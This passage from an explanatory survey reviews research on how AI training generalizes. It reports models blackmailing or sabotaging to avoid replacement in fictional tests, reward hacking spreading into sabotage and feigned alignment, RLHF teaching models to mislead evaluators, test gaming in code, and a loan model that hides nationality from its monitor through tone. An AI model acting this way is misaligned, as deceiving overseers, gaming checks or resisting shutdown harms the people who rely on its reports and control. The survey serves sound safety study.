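How long a model trains also affects how well it generalizes. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment and tested the models throughout training. Llama's success under the new rule peaked at about the 140th of 1,100 saved versions and then declined, even as it kept improving under the old rule. Reinforcement learning later recovered much of the loss but never beat the early peak. It helped only if it began between versions 420 and 1,200, when the model already got a fair share of hands right but far from all of them.

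A developer who watched only the results under the old rule would have kept training well past the best version. Jin and colleagues suggest that imitation did damage in part because it treats any equation other than the one in the example as a mistake, even though a hand may have several correct solutions. A program that checks answers can reward all of them.

### Longer training and more solutions

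In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern when models imitated long reasoning on many different mathematics problems. After one pass through about 20,000 examples, Qwen3-14B was better at mathematics, only slightly better at science and coding, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better at all four than before this training. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that imitation doesn't generalize.

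The researchers also compared several kinds of training data:

| What the model imitated | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 77.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| A larger model's final solutions | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| The larger model's full reasoning | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
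| Full reasoning about a number game | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The first three kinds of data covered the same problems, and the human-written solutions gave the worst results in every column. This shows that human authorship is a poor substitute for approval. Nobody had checked whether these solutions were a good way to teach the task, while a program had at least checked the larger model's answers. The human-written solutions were also short, and some left out steps, so the comparison doesn't show that models learn badly from good human work.

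The number game involved combining a few numbers to reach a target, yet reasoning about it improved the model's science and coding. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and abandoning unpromising attempts. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the full reasoning on mathematics and mostly copied its length. Whether imitation generalized thus depended on the data, the length of training and the model, so the training method alone is a weak basis for predicting this.

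Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning may also use more solutions than imitation, with eight attempts at each problem instead of one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitating one correct solution per problem did less well. Imitating about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found, nearly closed the gap, and adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers closed the rest.

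That last step complicates any simple contrast between approved and successful methods, because the added solutions were neither approved nor successful. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contained useful steps despite the wrong answer. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rarely used ways of solving a problem, and that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on other tasks.

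Some of the original gap may have had little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, a model that imitated a larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing would have given about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to extract many of the answers.

### Better reasoning and weaker refusals

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the training that improved reasoning also made models less safe. The researchers gave three models 300 harmful requests before and after training on mathematics. Models that had imitated the full reasoning complied much more often after training. The increase was much smaller for models that had imitated only the final solutions to the same problems.

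Before training, the models often refused immediately. After training on full reasoning, a model might begin with a warning, write that the request could be "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. A program that searched for such self-justification found it in 6.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses before training, 31.0% after training on final solutions, and 67.3% after training on full reasoning. These figures are approximate because the program relied on set phrases.

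Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that they treated a refusal as another obstacle. If so, the harm came from a habit that people would approve of in mathematics. An overseer could have read the training solutions and found every step sensible without foreseeing what the same persistence would do elsewhere. People who approve of a step in one kind of task may not approve of it in another, which is one reason to teach models why people approve of certain conduct.

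### When answer rewards teach a judge to check steps

Rewarding correct answers sometimes teaches a model to assess reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues trained judges on answer labels, but the judges' verdicts on individual steps agreed with those labels only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for human step labels. The researchers suspect that checking the steps was easier for the judges than working out the answer.

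Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method on this effect. Their judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution as valid or not, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the step labels are not rewarded. After training on 3,200 solutions, one judge's score for finding the first mistake in a solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A judge trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5, though it used an older model. Training raised another judge's score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without reasoning.

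They also proved a result about when this should work:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how many bits of information the judge's written reasoning Z gives about which steps are correct, Y, beyond what the judge's first reading R provides. The right side is the judge's uncertainty about the correct verdict D after that first reading, minus both an amount that depends on the judge's error rate Pₑ and the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the judge knew which steps were correct.

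Suppose a judge starts with no idea whether a solution is right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and ends up wrong 5% of the time, which subtracts 0.29 bits. If the steps fully determine the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.71 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the steps would still leave 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing if a surface cue reveals the verdict at first reading, because the judge then has little uncertainty to resolve by checking steps.

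Steps and outcomes are closely linked in mathematics, where one invalid step usually makes the answer wrong. The link is weaker when an AI agent searches the web or uses software, because it may fail by leaving something out without taking any wrong step. On tasks of this kind, the same training raised the judge's accuracy at finding the first mistake only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Another judge became worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

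A judge can also stop checking steps while its verdicts improve. Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts improved steadily, but its score for finding mistakes peaked early and then fell, which a developer looking only at the verdicts would have missed. Fan and colleagues think the model had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without locating the error. They suggest stopping training when the verdicts level off and the judge's responses become shorter, which requires no step labels.

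Even a judge that checks steps well has learned which steps lead to rewarded answers, and people may not approve of those steps. Uesato and colleagues expected rewarded and approved steps to overlap more in mathematics than elsewhere, since a model can, for example, raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. In the loan experiment, using nationality, which was forbidden, led to the rewarded decision more reliably than using cash flow did. Most of these comparisons used models trained on mathematics, where human approval of steps probably adds the least because answer rewards already encourage much of the same reasoning.

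## Teaching models the reasons for approved conduct

Examples of good conduct don't show why it is good. Ren and colleagues' models learned persistence from sound mathematics and then used it to get around their own refusals. A model trained on refusals might likewise learn to refuse only in stories that resemble the training stories. Several teams have therefore added reasons to the training data, and in some experiments they kept the conduct roughly the same while changing the reasons.

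### Refusals with fuller reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct unethical behavior that its Claude models showed in fictional tests. Each test gave a model working on its own an unethical way to reach its goal or avoid replacement. In one, the model could use emails about an affair to blackmail the engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

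The researchers first used Claude to generate many similar stories and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model refused to misbehave in situations much like the test. The misalignment rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training and again kept only the refusals. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on the best set of them cut the rate to about 3%.

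The original refusals contained some reasons. In one, a model that assessed damage to fishing boats declined to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity, but it wrote mostly about the safety of the boats. In a response from the improved set, a model objected that the measure used to judge it was unfair, explained why it still couldn't falsify the records, and planned to raise the problem through proper channels. The experiment therefore compared brief with fuller reasoning, and the fuller responses also showed a better way to handle a grievance. The reasoning appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace.

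### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asked whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declined to choose a figure, explained why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggested ways to speed up their approval.

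| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in stories like the test, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improved the users' questions | 2% |
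| Advice, without the step that rewrote the final answers | 19% |

Measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, the advice worked as well as about 28 times as much text resembling the test. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to match it more closely. Without this step, the advice hardly helped. The rewriting could have changed what Claude advised as well as the reasons it gave, so this result is weaker evidence about reasons than the comparison between two sets of refusals.

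Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on stories like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on these stories. A model can pass the blackmail test because it has become less willing to harm people, or because it has learned what to do in this kind of story. Training on thousands of similar stories makes the second explanation more likely. Because the test then resembles the training data, a good score is only weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

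Anthropic changed many things between those two models, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the stories caused the difference. But Kutasov and colleagues found the same pattern in experimental versions of Sonnet 4. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score on an automated assessment covering a wider range of misconduct, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of stories resembling the test.

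### One preference with two possible reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasons more directly. A *model spec* is a document that describes how a model should behave. *Midtraining* comes between a model's initial training on general text and the fine-tuning that teaches it how to act in conversations.

The researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified them by saying that people should favour affordable things, and the other by saying that people should favour American things. The experiment then had three steps:

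1. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents discussing the affordability spec, and another copy on documents discussing the American one.
2. They fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences.
3. They tested both copies on subjects that the cheese conversations didn't cover.

The affordability model tended to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the other model tended to agree with pro-American political opinions. Someone could have predicted the direction in which each model's preferences would spread by knowing which documents it had read, but not from the cheese conversations alone. This is good evidence that reasons can make at least the direction of a model's behaviour more predictable.

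The size of the effect is much harder to foresee. Documents praising affordable things might make a model prefer them even if it never saw a conversation about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, therefore measured what the documents and the conversations achieved together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

joint effect = both − conversations only − documents only + neither

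Suppose a model chooses the affordable option 50% of the time after neither kind of training, 60% after the documents only and 55% after the conversations only. If the rate after both is 65%, the joint effect is 65 − 55 − 60 + 50 = 0, and the documents haven't changed what the model learned from the conversations. If the rate is 80%, the joint effect is 15 points.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, which gave 12 estimates of the joint effect. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the joint effect was 16 points with the American documents and about zero with the affordability documents. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, whereas Li and colleagues had averaged over four runs, so some of the variation may be chance. But a developer who relied on the original result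 would have been wrong about several of these models.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues also applied midtraining to the kind of misconduct that Anthropic had found in Claude. They wrote a spec explaining, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec and then on conversations that followed it. They tested the models in scenarios more elaborate than any in those conversations, in which a model discovers that a company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee.

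| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The conversations in the second row already included reasoning that followed the spec, so the documents helped even when the examples did more than refuse. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and found similar rates for the last row, 3% and 11%.

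The advantage depended on how much ordinary fine-tuning followed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed only about a tenth as many conversations with written reasoning to do as well as it did without them. With 80,000 conversations, though, it almost never misbehaved, with or without the documents. Heavy fine-tuning may make the documents unnecessary, or the test may be too easy to reveal a remaining difference. The results for Sonnet 4.5 are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

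The documents gave the models both rules and reasons, so the researchers ran another experiment to separate their effects. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split them into many sub-rules to match the length of the spec with explanations. The amount of training text was the same for all three. Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the rules alone.

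Reasons and sub-rules differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. The table shows how often they found it.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule's wording can seem to permit what its purpose forbids, and no list of sub-rules covers every case. The researchers identified policy misuse by reading the models' reasoning. A model could learn to stop writing excuses that cite policy while still misbehaving, although overall misconduct also fell.

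### When examples conflict with the reasons

Reasons can settle what ambiguous examples mean, but developers can rarely guarantee that every later example will agree with those reasons. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented shipping business in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk either follows a charter that ranks qualified crews without considering cost or chooses the cheapest crew.

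The researchers trained one copy of a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who minimise cost. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In another version, they replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that followed the opposite motive. They tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted.

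| Motive in the documents | Choices that followed it, after ambiguous examples only | After 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Minimise cost | 92% | 46% |

What fits the examples helps explain why the change happened despite the documents' 190 million tokens. After the researchers added 164 cases favouring low cost, minimising cost explained all 8,192 examples, while the charter explained only 98% of them. The documents worked like the human prior in imitative generalization, which a much better fit to the data can outweigh. A developer who accidentally rewards a few bad actions might therefore teach a model the wrong motive, however well the documents explain the right one.

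The charter model trained on 2% opposing examples usually chose the cheaper crew, but it answered questions on the charter's clauses about as accurately as the other charter model and endorsed them about as often. An overseer who asked it about its principles would therefore have predicted its choices poorly. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar but smaller inconsistency in their own models, which gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think.

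Documents also helped less with rules that no later example demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, it complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. This is a significant weakness because reasons are supposed to be most useful for conduct that nobody has demonstrated.

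The effect on misconduct was more robust. When Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 6% of the time. Replacing 2% of the good responses in fine-tuning with bad ones raised the rate to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. When 20% of the responses were bad, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as the original model.

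Researchers disagree about how well the effects of this training persist through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the models' blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless conduct.

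OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a largely negative result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. The documents included the AIs' reasons for rejecting the alternative. The researchers then trained both models to reason about mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The models still differed on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but scored about the same on five of seven conversational tests. On one of the other two, the model trained on bad choices did better. On agentic tests, neither model differed clearly from one trained without such documents.

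The OpenAI researchers deliberately left out safety training, so their models never practised acting on the reasons. Their documents also described fictional choices rather than a particular assistant's principles. The result is therefore compatible with the successes at Anthropic, where later training taught or rewarded similar conduct. It is evidence that documents alone do not determine how a model behaves.

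### Permission to cheat

Developers can also change a model's reason for bad conduct. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic describe a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then went on to sabotage AI safety research. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims.

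The researchers then added a line to the training prompts asking the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the tasks. The model cheated just as often, but it misbehaved in other ways no more than a model that had never learned to cheat. A milder prompt, which said only that the task was to make the grading program accept the answer, also worked. When the prompt forbade cheating and the model learned to cheat anyway, its other misconduct got worse. Similarly, bluffing in a card game is no evidence of whether someone would lie to a friend, because the rules allow bluffing.

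Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the use of *inoculation prompts* in supervised fine-tuning. These are instructions that ask for an unwanted trait during training and that developers remove before using the model. In the simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often kept the capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

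They then trained models on three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and a taste for unpopular art and music. Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broader misconduct in all three cases. The prompt didn't stop the models from learning the narrow behaviour, which they showed even without the prompt.

The prompt's content mattered more than its form. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In another test, the researchers first taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked almost as well as an inoculation prompt that mentioned Spanish directly, but a name linked to capital letters in the same way was less effective.

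Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the training examples less surprising. If the prompt already makes Spanish answers probable, training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the technique at the same time in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this. In four of their five comparisons, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

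In one of their experiments, they trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was favourable and every other review was not. The test data reversed this link. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. Naming a different topic, such as food, worked much less well. The researchers could write the right prompt only because they knew about the link, just as the judges in the experiment with professors and nurses knew that gender was misleading.

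Inoculation is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened its benefit. Few people would have predicted these effects from the meaning of the prompts.

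### Misconduct that returns with the prompt

Inoculation may teach a model to misbehave only when something resembling the training prompt is present. Removing the prompt would then hide the misbehavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by changing the prompts that models received after training.

They began with a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. Earlier research had found that this harmless reason prevented emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on these data behaved well on the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar statement about preparing a class. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers, with or without the statement. The effect wasn't universal, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the statement.

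Even a prompt that meant the opposite of the training prompt could trigger the trained behavior. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer questions in a distinctive format with facts that matched Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in that format. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies almost never did. But the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers restored the prompt, and it was substantial when they used the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", even though the meaning of that instruction would lead someone to predict the reverse.

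The results also varied widely between identically trained copies. With the harmless prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler, while others made the claim in up to 90% of responses. A different inoculation prompt, about answering like a well-known person from the 20th century, left a much narrower set of triggers.

Dubiński and colleagues thought the problem might be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own responses. To imitate this, they trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. With the original inoculation prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. It gave none with harmless or opposite prompts. The advantage didn't hold for every model they tested, but training on a model's own answers is closer to what MacDiarmid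 and colleagues did.

Inoculation can still be useful despite this criticism. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, but their broader misconduct nearly disappeared, so not everything they learned depended on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculation often reduced misconduct even when a trigger was present. But a low rate of misconduct on standard questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when a user's prompt resembles one from training.

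Later research suggests that people can partly predict which prompts will be triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activity under different prompts before it responded. Prompts brought back more of the unwanted behaviour when the activity they produced was more similar to the activity produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted how strongly a prompt would trigger the behaviour better than similarity between the texts did. However, people need to know the original inoculation prompt to make this prediction, and a company's customers usually won't.

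Varying the wording in training didn't solve the problem in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used several inoculation prompts containing an invented word for a quarantined environment. Every cue tested afterwards increased misconduct, and prompts saying the model was not in such an environment often did too. The models seem to have responded more to the word itself than to what the prompts said about it.

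### Reasons that nobody had to endorse

These experiments support the view that stated reasons affect how models generalize, but they don't test whether people's endorsement of those reasons matters. Claude wrote the dilemmas, the advice and the final revisions in Anthropic's most efficient dataset, and another model checked many of the refusals. People had set out the principles in Claude's constitution, but they didn't approve each of the thousands of answers. Nobody compared reasons people had approved with equally detailed reasons they had rejected.

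Few people would approve of some of the reasons that worked. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" explains bad conduct without justifying it, yet it limited how far that conduct spread. In the cheese experiment, both the American documents and the affordability documents influenced what the model learned, and the method didn't require anyone to prefer one value to the other. A developer with bad aims could presumably use midtraining to teach those aims too.

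Anthropic's researchers also chose among many versions of their training data partly by how much each reduced misconduct in tests. The reasoning they kept was therefore both acceptable to them and successful, so it's hard to tell how much either property contributed. The researchers repeatedly describe their results as surprising. For example, training against misconduct worked better when they added descriptions of software tools to conversations that didn't need them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings.

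## Methods trained to win approval

Approval helps people pick out robust methods only if they approve those methods more often than brittle ones. Training can undermine this, because a model rewarded for winning approval learns to use whatever people approve of, including methods that only look sound.

Suppose a model can answer a type of question in 100 ways and at first uses them all equally often. Ten are sound, and people approve their answers 80% of the time. Another 88 are brittle and unconvincing, and people approve their answers 5% of the time. The last two are brittle but very persuasive, and people approve their answers 95% of the time. Before training, people approve about 14% of all answers. Sound methods produce 56% of the approved answers but only 10% of all answers, so approval is quite informative about whether a method is sound.

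Training then shifts the model towards the methods that win approval most often. If training continues long enough, only the two persuasive methods remain. People then approve 95% of the answers, but none comes from a sound method. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model had improved a lot.

This happens only if some brittle method is more persuasive than every sound one and training produces it. If people could always recognize the flaws in the two persuasive methods, the same training would leave only sound ones.

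### Models that became more convincing

Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write responses that the second one rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

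The researchers trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. They tried one reward from a model of people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from a model of preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two responses to the same prompt. They trained another small model to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

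Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
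| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more convincing and its arguments contained fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its structure was clear enough that evaluators could easily find the error. People were more likely to approve the programs after training despite understanding them less, so approval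 became a worse sign of both endorsement and correctness.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, accuracy improved, and when the models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is evidence for training on results instead of approval where a developer can check the answers.

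The researchers tried to detect flawed programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a detector that had almost perfectly identified such programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from their own model.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked quickly, so the error rates are weak evidence about today's models or more careful judges. But later experiments found related problems, including the shopping chatbots that pleased customers with bad advice and the loan model that hid nationality from its monitor.

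### Explanations that sound right

A developer could ask the model to explain itself and penalise explanations that sound fishy, as a commenter on Barnes's post about imitative generalization proposed. Roughly, the reward would be

reward = accuracy of the prediction − suspiciousness of the explanation

A model can do well on both terms by using one method for the first and describing a different one for the second. In the loan task, for example, it could decide by nationality but explain its decision in terms of cash flow. Nothing in the proposal ties the explanation to the model's actual reasoning, as noted in the reply to the commenter.

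Training pressure on a model's reasoning trace can likewise make the trace less informative about how the model reached its answer.

A model's explanation can also differ from its method when nobody penalises honesty. In the loan experiment, the researchers later found that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's score in one version, so the model would have earned more by mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same, and the monitor hardly ever detected a mention. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly, so it learned to use nationality indirectly. If so, training a model not to say something unacceptable may not stop it from acting on it.

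### Crediting each step separately

The loan experiment was one of three tests of *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues designed to keep a model to plans that its overseer understands. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action at step i credit for the rewards that follow it:

credit = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A model can therefore learn to take an early step purely because it raises a later reward, even if no person understands the plan. MONA removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

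credit = rᵢ + aᵢ

The term aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future, made without seeing the results. The optimization is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because later rewards don't affect what the model learns about earlier steps, but the approval is *non-myopic* because the overseer considers the action's future effects. A model can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that seem useful to the overseer.

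The loan task shows the difference. The monitor scored each rewritten application from −1, for openly discussing nationality, to 0, for not mentioning it. A correct decision then earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Nationality always gave the correct decision, while cash flow gave it 70% of the time, so a model that relied on cash flow earned an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for its decisions. The table shows the average credit for different ways of writing the application, assuming that γ = 1 and that the second step makes the best use of what it reads.

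| Rewritten application | Monitor's score | Average decision reward | Credit in ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Conveys nationality through tone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States nationality openly | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hidden message. MONA gives it the same credit as a neutral rewrite, so the model has no incentive to learn it, even though the monitor can't detect it. But the model has no incentive to avoid it either, so in this task MONA would do little to correct a model that already hid messages.

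Both versions of the model received the same feedback on each step. This shows a weakness in process supervision as developers often practise it. Rewarding acceptable steps doesn't prevent a hidden plan if rewards from later steps also count towards earlier ones, because the model can learn to take steps that both seem acceptable and serve the plan.

### Results in the other two environments

In the coding environment, the model wrote the tests for its own code and earned credit for valid, correct tests whether or not they covered the whole problem. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and sorted the list. Overall, the MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on tests the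 researchers had held back.

The original model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this makes the experiment less realistic, but both training methods started from the same prompt.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game in which an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and earn nearly twice as much. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, while agents trained with MONA learned to push in one box. MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera every time when training began, because the approval in this game favoured the intended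 moves.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate methods that counted rewards a few moves ahead. When they added random errors to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to solve the task reliably, but looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Even with large errors, there was a distance at which agents did well without the trick. Agents could safely look further ahead when the trick took more moves, but developers usually won't know how many moves an unknown trick needs, so the researchers recommend a cautious estimate.

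MONA deals only with tricks that take several steps. In the coding environment, a model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, which took just one step. MONA also would not have prevented the problem Wen and colleagues found, because each of their models gave a single answer and earned a single reward for it.

### Why the overseer must not see the results

If approval depends on what actually happens after an action, it reintroduces the later rewards that MONA removed. The hidden use of nationality came back this way when a fixed copy's loan decisions determined the approval, even though the model being trained was still myopic.

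A very accurate forecast can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer of the loan model uses a prediction market, where traders bet on outcomes, to forecast how much reward a rewrite will lead to. Traders may notice the nationality hidden in the rewrite's tone and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve it without knowing why it works. A few months after publishing the method, the researchers warned more generally against using a highly accurate simulator to see an action's outcome and then approving the action because that outcome looks good. The model could learn to bring about outcomes that look good but aren't.

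The restriction is less strict about immediate effects. In discussing how MONA might train an AI to use a computer, one of the researchers recommended showing the overseer the screen that appears right after each action. This would prevent many simple mistakes and seemed safe. The overseer still wouldn't see how the whole task turned out.

Basing approval on foresight has a drawback when people's expectations are inaccurate, as those of the shopping chatbots' customers were. Farquhar and colleagues would still base approval on foresight and use other methods to help overseers catch misleading answers. MONA does not solve the problem of catching those answers, so their approach depends on progress with it.

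### Learning to approve

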